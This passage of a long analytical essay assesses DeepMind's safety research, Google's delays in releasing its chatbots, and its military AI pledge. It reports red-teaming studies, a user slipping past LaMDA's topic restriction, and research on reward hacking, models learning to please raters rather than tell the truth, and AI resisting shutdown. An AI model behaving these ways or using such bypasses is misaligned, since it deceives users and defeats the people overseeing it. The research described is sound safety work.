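By 2021 DeepMind was also studying the dangers of its own language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), which Laura Weidinger led and Iason Gabriel co-wrote, sorted 21 risks into six groups: discrimination and abuse, leaks of private or dangerous information, falsehoods, deliberate misuse, harm from treating a chatbot as a person, and wider social and environmental harm. The paper gave developers a checklist, although *Stochastic Parrots* had already made many of the same points.

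Two months later, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described a way to search for such faults automatically. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) One language model wrote questions, a chatbot based on Gopher answered them, and a third program flagged offensive answers. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive reply. The researchers then rewarded the questioning model for provoking bad answers, and the rate rose above 40%. But its questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

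The method also revealed that the chatbot leaked private training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own. But the questioning model may never generate some kinds of attack, and the program that checks the answers may miss harmful ones, so Perez and his co-authors recommended using the method alongside human testers.

### Replaceability

A result that somebody else would have reached anyway earns credit only for the time it saved. Legg takes a modest view of DeepMind's contribution. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that good ideas are often "in the air", and that researchers about to publish often find somebody else has a very similar idea. He was talking about AI progress in general, but the point applies to safety research too.

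The table gives rough guesses of how much longer each result would have taken without DeepMind.

| Work | Nearest alternative | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility, 2016 | Armstrong's existing research at Oxford and with MIRI | 6 |
| Learning from preferences, 2017 | OpenAI, working alone | 3 |
| AI Safety Gridworlds, 2017 | OpenAI's Safety Gym in 2019, which covered fewer problems | 24 |
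| Reward-modelling plan, 2018 | Similar plans at OpenAI in the same year | 6 |
| Specification-gaming list, 2018–20 | Other people's shorter lists | 6 |
| Language-model harms, 2021 | *Stochastic Parrots* and later university surveys | 3 |
| Automated red teaming, 2022 | Anthropic and university groups | 6 |
| Goal misgeneralisation, 2022 | Langosco and colleagues, who were first | 2 |

The date of a competing paper doesn't show how much later the work would have appeared without DeepMind. Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) about seven months after DeepMind's paper, but people wrote its 38,961 attacks. The better comparison is a paper from later that year in which language models wrote tests for other language models. Ethan Perez, who had led the DeepMind paper, led that one at Anthropic. He was a doctoral student at New York University when he did the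 DeepMind project, and might well have done something similar elsewhere.

DeepMind published all of this work, so Google could have used the same ideas whoever discovered them. The papers mainly benefited the rest of the world, and they are weak evidence of whether DeepMind made Google safer, except where Google needed to employ the researchers to apply their ideas.

To estimate those benefits, multiply the months saved by the number of researchers who used the result and by how much more useful it made their work:

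credit = months × researchers × improvement

Learning from preferences is a good test because DeepMind shared the work. OpenAI could very likely have done it alone. Christiano had been writing about the idea since 2015, and Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people from the start instead of simulated feedback. DeepMind supplied half of the authors and long experience with Atari games. Suppose that OpenAI would have needed three more months without DeepMind, that 20 researchers built on the result, and that it made their work 50% more useful. DeepMind's credit is then

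3 × 20 × 0.5 = 30 researcher-months

Splitting the credit between the two labs is harder. Suppose the work would have come three months later without DeepMind, nine months later without OpenAI, and 18 months later without either. Removing one lab at a time credits DeepMind with three months and OpenAI with nine, which leaves six of the 18 uncredited. The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides all 18 by averaging the months each lab saves when it joins first and when it joins second. DeepMind saves nine months if it joins first and three if it joins second, so it gets six, and OpenAI gets 12. The Shapley value is a sensible way to share praise, but three months is the right figure for what would have changed without DeepMind.

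DeepMind's credit also depends on the authors' careers. It deserves little for Christiano's. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had left OpenAI, where he last ran the language-model alignment team, for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Leike, however, worked on this subject at DeepMind for more than four years before he took over Christiano's old team in early 2021. In 2023 he became joint head of a larger safety team at OpenAI, and he left for Anthropic a year later. If his experience at DeepMind made a team of ten 10% more effective for three years, that adds 36 × 10 × 0.1 = 36 researcher-months, more than the paper itself adds. OpenAI might have trained him just as well if he had gone there first, in which case the figure is close to zero.

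The Gridworlds had no obvious rival. Leike and his co-authors knew of no comprehensive set of safety tests, only a few simple tasks in software from OpenAI. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the Gridworlds beside Safety Gym, in which simulated robots have to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas. Safety Gym appeared two years later and dealt with only part of the same ground. But the games were very simple, so suppose that ten researchers used them and that their work became 5% more useful:

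24 × 10 × 0.05 = 12 researcher-months

If these guesses are right, a result that OpenAI would have had three months later earns more credit than one that nobody else would have produced for two years, because originality helps only if people need the result. The ranking is fragile, though, since AI Safety Gridworlds would come out ahead if it had made that work 15% more useful.

### Training people and making the subject respectable

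DeepMind's first safety hire, in about 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time. Legg told Patel that the man feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career, even though he had already published on safety. Four years later, in *Learning through human feedback* on DeepMind's website, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) announced joint work with OpenAI and mentioned a team dedicated to technical AI safety. By then, a young researcher could work on safety at one of the most admired laboratories in the world, with good pay and colleagues who didn't think the subject was eccentric.

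Legg believes that having a safety group inside a successful AGI company gave the subject some credibility. This is plausible, but DeepMind was not the only source of that credibility. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a wide audience in 2014, and *Concrete Problems* gave machine-learning researchers a respectable list of topics in 2016. DeepMind's main advantage was having just built AlphaGo, the world's best Go player, which made its researchers' worries hard to dismiss.

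Training people was probably worth more than any one paper. Suppose that 30 people worked on long-term safety at DeepMind by 2022, that one in five would otherwise have chosen another subject, and that those six each spent four years on safety. That comes to 6 × 48 = 288 researcher-months. Even if the true figure is a fifth of that, it is nearly twice the estimate for the preference-learning paper.

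DeepMind also chose to fund safety research. Rohin Shah told Wiblin that the lab had a safety team well before he joined and "didn't need to have it". He now runs that team, so he is not neutral, but little of its early work had any obvious commercial use, which supports his claim. The main exception turned out to be learning from preferences.

### Did preference learning help safety or products?

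A language model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, which it had trained on people's preferences to follow instructions. It used the same method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, according to a report quoted in the discussion of Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

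One critic in that discussion argues that safety researchers removed an obstacle to selling AI. He estimates that ChatGPT alone brought an extra $10bn of investment into AI, and he credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. If he is right, DeepMind helped start the race that Hassabis had hoped to avoid.

Christiano replies that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and based on a better model than most people had tried. He thinks OpenAI could have achieved nearly the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations. Comparisons he had seen between a version of GPT-3.5 trained without a reward model and one trained with RLHF suggested that RLHF made a real but modest improvement.

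The critic's best evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that this made it commercially useless. Another participant answered that Microsoft had done a poor job, arguing that Google's chatbot LaMDA had avoided some of the same faults in early 2022 without RLHF. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained the Bing chatbot.

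Christiano also argues that companies would have developed RLHF once they needed it. Another commenter objected that Christiano's own safety work would then have made no difference either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science has its effect this way. He is right, but this applies to harm as well as benefit. If DeepMind takes credit for three months of safety progress, it can't excuse the commercial effects by saying somebody else would have caused them.

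DeepMind's share of the harm is probably small for the same reason that its share of the benefit is small. A three-month delay to RLHF in 2017 might have shrunk to one month by 2022, because RLHF became commercially important only once OpenAI had large language models, and the delay would not have held those up. The critic guesses that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. If ChatGPT would have come out a year later without RLHF, a one-month delay accounts for a twelfth of that effect, or about a week. Christiano estimates the whole effect at one to four weeks, which would make DeepMind's share a day or two.

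The strongest point in Christiano's favour is that safety researchers had the method for several years before it mattered much to anyone's profits. They needed it for more ambitious plans, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems. But he admits that those plans worked poorly with the models of the time and that he had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100, so the early start helped less than he had hoped. If it made the 20 researchers' work only 25% more useful, DeepMind's credit falls from 30 researcher-months to 15.

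RLHF may also hide problems. People reward answers that look good, so a model may learn to please them instead of telling the truth, much as the simulated hand learned to look successful on camera. Christiano replies that researchers can study this failure properly only after somebody has built the method. Learning from preferences probably did a little more good than harm, and DeepMind's part in both was modest.

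### What researchers still use

Developers still train chatbots on human preferences, but they have changed the method substantially. AI systems now make many of the comparisons people used to make, and some versions train the language model directly on those comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward answers that a computer can check. The more ambitious part of the 2018 plan, in which AI systems help people evaluate more capable AI systems, is still a research project.

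The Gridworlds have unexpectedly come back into use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the grids to language models in text, without telling them the objective or what counts as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses five of the games, including the ones with the box and the off switch, and adds five realistic office tasks, such as moving a company's database, that pose the same dangers. The grids are useful because researchers know exactly what the safe choice is, but good behaviour on a tiny grid is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with access to real computers.

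Goal misgeneralisation is now a standard term in the field. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats it and badly chosen goals as the two general ways in which training can produce a dangerous agent. Its example of misgeneralisation is a program that learns to run to the end of a level instead of collecting the coin there. Specification gaming is also still a problem, though researchers more often call it reward hacking. Automated red teaming has become routine. The list of 21 harms is dated, mainly because it was written before agents could act on their own for hours.

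The 2016 proof about off switches has had the least practical use. Keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown is more urgent now than it was then, but the proof doesn't apply to language models. They don't learn by Q-learning, and a model that has read about shutdown can reason about it without having experienced it.

Shah's team now has less need for new ideas of this kind. He told Wiblin that the team increasingly needs people who will carry out the obvious measures rather than look for the ideal one and write a paper about it.

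## Why the chatbots were held back before 2023

Safety research protects the public only if companies act on it. Before 2023, Google showed caution most visibly by not releasing its best chatbots. This was *release caution*, the holding back of a finished model or paper for any reason. DeepMind held back a chatbot too, but it deserves credit for Google's caution only if Google would have launched something sooner without DeepMind.

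### Meena and LaMDA

In January 2020 researchers at Google Brain introduced Meena, a 2.6bn-parameter chatbot trained on 40bn words of social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages. Specificity matters because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" makes sense 70% of the time. It is never specific, so its average is 35%. Meena scored 79%, against 86% for people and 56% for the best older chatbot in the comparison.

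Google published sample conversations but no demonstration that outsiders could try. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) attributed this to the difficulty of dealing with safety and bias. They wrote that Google might release the model itself to researchers in the coming months, but it never did.

Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Its largest version had 137bn parameters, about 50 times as many. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists safety objectives based on Google's AI Principles. Paid workers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them attempts to make it misbehave, and other workers marked the replies that violated an objective. LaMDA learned to predict these marks. When a user wrote to it, it drafted several replies, discarded any it rated too risky and chose the best of the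 rest.

LaMDA could also check its facts. In one conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was mostly over when she held her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, LaMDA dropped the claim and mentioned her Japanese flower arranging instead. In tests, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. But when LaMDA played Mount Everest for educational purposes, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the testers couldn't trace to a source. Google Research's *LaMDA* (2022) stressed that this was not the final version and described its way of measuring safety as "very early work".

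Google allowed limited access to LaMDA from August 2022, when it began letting small groups try it through an app. One version in the app was supposed to talk only about dogs. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a user who had got around this restriction by asking LaMDA to discuss something else and add a remark about dogs at the end.

DeepMind had little visible part in holding back the chatbots. Thoppilan and co-authors cite DeepMind's list of 21 harms from language models, but they took their objectives from Google's principles. Marian Croak, the executive in charge of Google's responsible AI teams, was one of the co-authors.

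### How Sparrow worked

DeepMind introduced Sparrow, a chatbot built on its language model Chinchilla, on 22 September 2022, less than ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sparrow was meant to be helpful, correct and harmless, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) breaks these aims down into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow was not to make threats, offer financial advice or claim to have feelings.

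Paid raters read unfinished conversations and picked the best of several possible replies. In a separate task, DeepMind asked each rater to trick Sparrow into breaking a single rule. Using one rule at a time helped because people who were told only to provoke something harmful seldom thought of asking for financial advice. Raters also agreed more often about whether Sparrow had broken a specific rule than about whether it had said something "harmful".

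DeepMind used these judgements to train two further models. A preference model predicted how much people would like a reply, and a rule model predicted the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. DeepMind then trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, with both predictions as the reward. The training used questions from people, hostile questions written by another language model, and Sparrow's conversations with itself.

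For factual questions, Sparrow could write a Google search query, read a passage of up to about 500 characters from one of the results and show it beside the answer. The best version drafted eight replies to every message, four of them based on search results, and chose the one with the highest score:

score = e^P / (e^P + e^A) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here P is the preference model's score for the reply, A is the average preference score, and each r is the estimated probability that the reply obeys one of the n rules. Suppose that a reply scores one point above average on preference and certainly obeys 22 rules, but has only a 10% chance of obeying the 23rd. Its score is

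0.73 × 0.1^(1/23) ≈ 0.73 × 0.90 ≈ 0.66

A reply of average appeal that obeys every rule scores only 0.5, so Sparrow would choose the one that probably breaks a rule. With so many rules, Sparrow could choose an appealing reply despite one serious fault.

Raters judged 78% of the factual answers that Sparrow gave with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. Such an answer could still be false if the evidence was wrong, so some of the researchers checked a separate set of conversations themselves. They found about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, but admitted that anyone who looked for errors could easily find them.

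DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) reports that raters who tried to make the chatbot Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original chatbot, before it was trained to follow the rules, broke them about three times as often. But the training did not help with insults, stereotypes, or medical and legal advice. Sparrow often found web pages that supported bad medical answers, and to protect its raters' well-being, DeepMind had collected fewer examples of the most unpleasant conversations. Some biases also grew after the training. When asked deliberately ambiguous questions about people, Sparrow became less likely to say that it didn't know and more likely to rely on a stereotype.

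Glaese and her co-authors wrote that the rules for Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, would need substantial work before real-world use. Geoffrey Irving, who helped supervise the project, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because of its "biases and flaws of other types".

| Chatbot | Developer | Announced | Outside access before ChatGPT | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
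| Meena | Google Brain | January 2020 | None | Safety and bias |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | Small groups, from August 2022 | Unfinished work on safety and accuracy |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | Paid raters | Biases and other flaws |

When ChatGPT appeared, Google had been holding back Meena for 34 months and LaMDA for 18 months, and DeepMind had been holding back Sparrow for about two months. DeepMind's reasons were almost the same as those Google Brain had already given.

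### What the people involved say

At a company meeting in December 2022, Google employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity, since Google had had LaMDA for a while. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean answered that Google had similar technology, but that its mistakes would matter more because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because of this "reputational risk", as quoted from the same report in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. James Manyika, another senior executive, also urged caution that month, according to Curry's *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (2022).

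*Reputational risk* is the expected cost to a company's name and existing business if a product misbehaves in public. Sparrow's results give an idea of the scale. Suppose that Google had offered it to 10 million people who each had one conversation a day, and that 1% of them tried to make it break a rule. With a failure rate of 8%, Sparrow would have broken rules in

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 8,000

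conversations a day, and any of those users could have posted a screenshot. A start-up's chatbot might have failed just as often, but the start-up would have had no search engine whose reputation could suffer.

Google's managers also had in mind Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Kantrowitz reports in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, blames Tay and the fear of bad publicity for Google's reluctance. Nemade is convinced that Google would have kept LaMDA to itself without pressure from OpenAI.

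Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, gives a similar account. Daniel De Freitas had started a chatbot at Google as a side project, and Shazeer helped him build a much larger version. Shazeer told the investment firm a16z that it was a sensation inside the company, but that he and De Freitas came to think big companies faced "too much brand risk" to "ever launch anything fun". They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google later paid a reported $2.7bn to license its technology and bring Shazeer back, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

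In a talk that Stanford eCorner recorded in December 2025, Brin said Google had been too scared to release its chatbots because "chatbots say dumb things". He had given up his executive job in December 2019, a month before Google announced its chatbot Meena, so he was partly describing other people's fear. He also regretted making the opposite mistake with Google Glass, the company's smart glasses, which he thinks he tried to sell too early.

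Hassabis talked about larger dangers in an interview that TIME published in January 2023. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, rejecting an old Facebook motto. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and compared some developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. DeepMind was considering releasing Sparrow to a limited group in a "private beta" some time in 2023, but wanted to work first on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. That sounds at least as much like a concern for quality as for safety, and Sparrow could already cite sources in September 2022.

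All of these people had reasons to shape their accounts. A company would rather talk about safety than embarrassment, and people who left it over an unreleased product may be inclined to remember their bosses as timid. But the accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a safety failure in the chatbots of 2020 to 2022 usually meant an insult, a prejudiced remark or an invented fact, which would also embarrass the company. Google's researchers could sincerely cite safety while its executives worried about the brand, and both would have chosen to hold the chatbots back.

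### A DeepMind founder who wanted to launch

Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google, recalls wanting to release LaMDA despite skepticism within Google. He had become Google's vice president of AI product management and AI policy, according to Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he says in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. He recalls that about half of the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine the search business. The other half thought it was the future of search.

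A DeepMind founder who had once recruited outside reviewers to criticize his health division was pushing Google to launch a chatbot, while people at Google objected on safety grounds. If DeepMind's founders had been the main source of caution, one would expect the reverse.

Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business, so he benefits from a story in which he had more foresight than Google. ITPro also wrongly says that he was still at Google when ChatGPT launched. He had left early in 2022. But Thoppilan and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgements, which supports his claim that he was involved with LaMDA.

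He had left DeepMind by then and was not speaking for Hassabis or Legg, who may well have disagreed with him. Wanting to launch LaMDA wasn't necessarily reckless, since he may have thought a limited launch would expose its faults while it was still weak. But none of the people who describe the arguments over LaMDA mentions DeepMind objecting.

### Product interest, running costs and search advertising

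Google may also have held back because it saw no obvious product. Nemade's team thought of using LaMDA for characters in video games, or for a bot that would phone people to rescue them from awkward situations. DeepMind had no consumer products of its own, and Hassabis had long doubted that language was the best route to intelligence. Lack of interest could explain why few people at Google were in a hurry, but not why Google turned down those who were, such as Shazeer and Suleyman.

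Large chatbots were also slow and expensive to run. In 2020 a developer writing for VentureBeat doubted that even Meena could answer in under five seconds on typical hardware. Sparrow's best version had to write eight replies, and two searches, for every reply it showed. By 2025 Google was handling about 10 million searches a minute, according to Stanford's president in his conversation with Brin. If a chatbot's answer cost one cent, answering all of those searches would cost

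10,000,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 × $0.01 ≈ $53bn

a year, when Alphabet's entire operating profit in 2022 was about $75bn. Cost was therefore a good reason to keep LaMDA out of the search engine. But a trial for a million people who each got ten answers a day would have cost only about $37m a year, or 3% of what DeepMind spent in 2022. Google could easily have afforded that.

Search advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, so a successful LaMDA might have taken business from Google's search engine. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* reports that Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, described investors' fear that language models would take market share from Google. Suleyman seems to be the only person who worked on LaMDA to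 have said publicly that this fear delayed it, though executives would be unlikely to admit such a motive.

Companies without a search engine to protect were sometimes cautious too. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Meta, formerly Facebook, was bolder. It opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. In November it released a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, but took it down three days later because the model produced convincing nonsense. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, Sparrow might have reached the public sooner.

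### How little Sparrow's absence proves

DeepMind's decision to hold back Sparrow is weak evidence that it put safety first, because Google was already withholding a similar chatbot for its own reasons.

Consider two explanations. Either DeepMind's leaders cared enough about safety to hold Sparrow back by themselves, or they would have released it if Google had let them. Someone who is undecided gives each explanation a probability of 50%. If DeepMind's leaders were that concerned, there was perhaps a 95% chance that the public would not get Sparrow in 2022. If they weren't, the chance was still about 90%, because a company that wouldn't release LaMDA would hardly have let a subsidiary release Sparrow. The public did not get Sparrow, so the probability that DeepMind's leaders had this independent concern becomes

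(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The evidence has moved the estimate by about one percentage point.

The result would be very different if Google had launched LaMDA in 2021 and urged DeepMind to follow with a chatbot of its own. Without an independent concern for safety, DeepMind would then have had only, say, a 20% chance of holding Sparrow back. If it had done so anyway, the probability of independent concern would be

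(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

DeepMind might have passed this test, but it never had to take it.

Google would almost certainly have built LaMDA without DeepMind, and it had already declined to release Meena. As a rough guess, there is a 95% chance that Google without DeepMind would also have kept LaMDA from the general public until ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind therefore gets credit for at most a 5% chance of having prevented an earlier launch, and Suleyman's efforts slightly reduce that credit.

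### The debate over publishing Chinchilla

Publishing research is a better test of DeepMind's own judgement, because a technical paper is unlikely to harm the reputation of Google's search engine. Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the Chinchilla results would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use them to release powerful models without proper safeguards. The results showed how to get a more capable model from the same computing power. DeepMind's executives, who had the final say when the board disagreed, published the paper in March 2022. One reason, Hassabis said, was that "we weren't the only people to know".

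If DeepMind's rivals already knew the paper's findings, withholding it would not have delayed them much. But Hassabis was worried about less scrupulous companies, which had not necessarily worked out the findings themselves, and once published, the paper was available to everyone. Meta drew on it for LLaMA, a family of models that it offered to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody leaked the models onto the internet. Still, other researchers would probably have discovered the same things soon anyway.

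The debate is evidence that people at DeepMind took the risk seriously, since a lab that cared only about prestige would have had nothing to discuss. They still published the paper. Hassabis also told TIME that the industry might soon have to stop publishing openly because of "freeloaders" who read the research but contributed none of their own. He counted some countries among them, which suggests a concern about security, but a company that wanted to keep its discoveries from competitors would have made the same complaint.

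### When waiting became expensive

Google lost little by waiting until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ITPro reported that by the end of December Google was in a "code red" and Pichai was reassigning teams to work on AI. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. It ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, the model Google had been holding back since 2021.

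The old worries soon proved reasonable. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100bn in market value in a day. Mollman (2023) reports that some employees found the launch "demoralizing" and that, at a meeting in early March, they questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, about Google's plans. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, with a waiting list and a label that called it an experiment. The company still took some precautions, but it no longer waited to solve the problems before releasing a chatbot.

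Fear for the company's business could produce both the delay and the launch, as an invented example shows. Suppose Google's executives expected launching a chatbot to bring 3 points of benefit and do 10 points of damage to the company's reputation. While no competitor had a popular chatbot, waiting was worth 0 and launching was worth 3 − 10 = −7, so they waited. Then a competitor threatened to take away search users worth 12 points, whom Google could keep by launching. Waiting was now worth −12 and launching was still worth −7, so they launched, although the chatbot was no safer than before.

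Someone who held LaMDA back purely for the public's safety could also have changed their mind. ChatGPT had shown that millions of people would use an unreliable chatbot without any obvious disaster, and once it was available, keeping Bard private protected fewer people. Suppose, then, that Google had a 25% chance of launching by the end of March 2023 if safety had been its main motive, and an 80% chance if it had mainly been protecting its name and business. Starting from even odds, the probability that safety was the main motive falls to

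0.25 / (0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 0.24

This is much stronger evidence than the years of silence, when both motives pointed the same way.

DeepMind does a little better than Google on this test. Six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when Google was already in a hurry, Hassabis was still calling for restraint and considering only a private trial of Sparrow, which DeepMind never opened to the public. But DeepMind had no search engine to defend, so it had less to lose by waiting, and Hassabis is not known to have opposed the launch of Bard.

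TIME asked Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, what would happen if its leaders disagreed with Alphabet's or if someone crossed its ethical red lines. "We haven't had that issue yet," she said. She had good reason not to publicize a dispute with DeepMind's owner, but if her answer was candid, Google held back Meena and LaMDA for almost three years without DeepMind's leaders having to insist on it.

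## Google's weapons pledge as a test of DeepMind's influence

Google's decisions about military AI test DeepMind's influence better than its unreleased chatbots do. DeepMind's founders had a ban on military use written into the 2014 sale, so Google knew their position, and respecting it would sometimes mean giving up business. If DeepMind changed Google's conduct at all, the change should show in these decisions.

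The ban covered only DeepMind's own technology, so Google could honour it and still sell the armed forces AI from its other divisions. Before the 2023 merger, a change in Google's wider military policy would therefore be a sign that DeepMind had more influence than its founders had negotiated. Once DeepMind and Google Brain were building Gemini together, Google had to either abandon the ban or apply it to its most important AI product.

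### Project Maven

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, which The Intercept (2018) describes as an attempt to conceal its role. Its involvement became public in March 2018. Executives told employees that the contract was worth only $9m, but leaked emails showed that they hoped for $250m a year. Even $250m would have been about 0.2% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

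In April about 4,000 employees signed a petition telling Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". Some resigned in May. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports dozens of resignations, while IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* mentions only several. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following March.

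Google may not have cut every tie to Maven. The Intercept (2019) reports that Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told employees that internal reviewers had approved the project's new technology vendor. Google would have had little reason to review the vendor if it had no remaining connection to the work.

### The list of excluded uses

On 7 June 2018 Google published seven AI principles and a list of applications it would not pursue. The list covered weapons and other technology meant mainly to cause or "directly facilitate" injury to people. It also covered surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and technology likely to cause overall harm.

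Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge did not clearly rule out another project like Maven. Software that finds a truck in a video doesn't hurt anyone itself, but it may help someone decide to bomb the truck. Google alone would judge whether that counted as "directly" facilitating injury.

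The principles did affect at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10bn, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

### Who caused the pledge

DeepMind's leaders had publicly opposed autonomous weapons. In 2017 Hassabis and Suleyman signed a letter to the United Nations about the dangers, according to Data Center Knowledge. The *New York Times* reported in May 2018 that DeepMind's executives were completely opposed to military and surveillance work, and that some of the lab's employees had protested against Maven.

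There is little sign that these views decided the matter. Google took on Maven more than three years after it accepted DeepMind's ban, and DeepMind's managers are known mainly for assuring their own staff that the lab was not involved. This protected DeepMind's position but did not change Google's. DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but only in July 2018, a month after Google published its principles.

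Dean had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and in May 2018 he said that selling Gmail to the military was fine but that other cases were harder. DeepMind may have influenced him, since Google had owned DeepMind for more than a year when he signed the letter. Still, as Google's head of AI, he probably understood the objections to Maven without Hassabis explaining them.

The timing suggests that pressure from employees led Google to give up the contract. Google kept it while the objections were private and gave it up within two months of the petition. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that the company hoped to head off a rebellion. The press helped by publicising the project and exposing the gap between $9m and $250m, and Google could have ignored the employees for longer without that coverage. But journalists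 depended on documents that employees leaked, and would have had much less to publish without them.

Suppose Google had a 90% chance of excluding weapons by the end of 2018, given everything that happened that spring. Without DeepMind the chance might have been 85%, and without the employees' revolt perhaps 15%. DeepMind then gets credit for 5 percentage points and the employees for 75.

DeepMind's own ban may have had a separate effect. In August 2020 a small company, Heron Systems, used reinforcement learning to build a program that beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by a Pentagon research agency. DeepMind, one of the world's leading reinforcement learning laboratories, could probably have built something at least as good. But by then Google's principles would probably have kept DeepMind out of such work even without the sale condition. The condition mattered most from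 2014 to 2018, when the armed forces had less use for what DeepMind was making.

### The road back to the Pentagon

By November 2021, Google was seeking large military contracts again. Carpenter (2021) reported that Google was interested in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a successor to the $10bn contract. A year later, it won a share of the work alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Selling computing services didn't clearly break the 2018 pledge, but it gave Google a military business through which it could later sell Gemini.

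In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging its leaders to end military contracts. They were particularly concerned about Google's work for Israel. They wanted managers to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such use in future. TIME revealed the letter in August and reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

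The sale condition therefore seems to have lapsed before Google's public pledge did. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, writes that Google sells DeepMind's AI to armed forces including those of the United States and Israel. No date is known for a formal end to the ban, but Google's practice stopped matching it as DeepMind's technology became part of products for all of Google's customers.

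On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post that began with the company's annual responsible AI report and an update to its safety framework. They described three "core tenets" but didn't mention that Google had removed the list of excluded applications. The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), but they no longer rule out weapons by name.

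### Hassabis's defence

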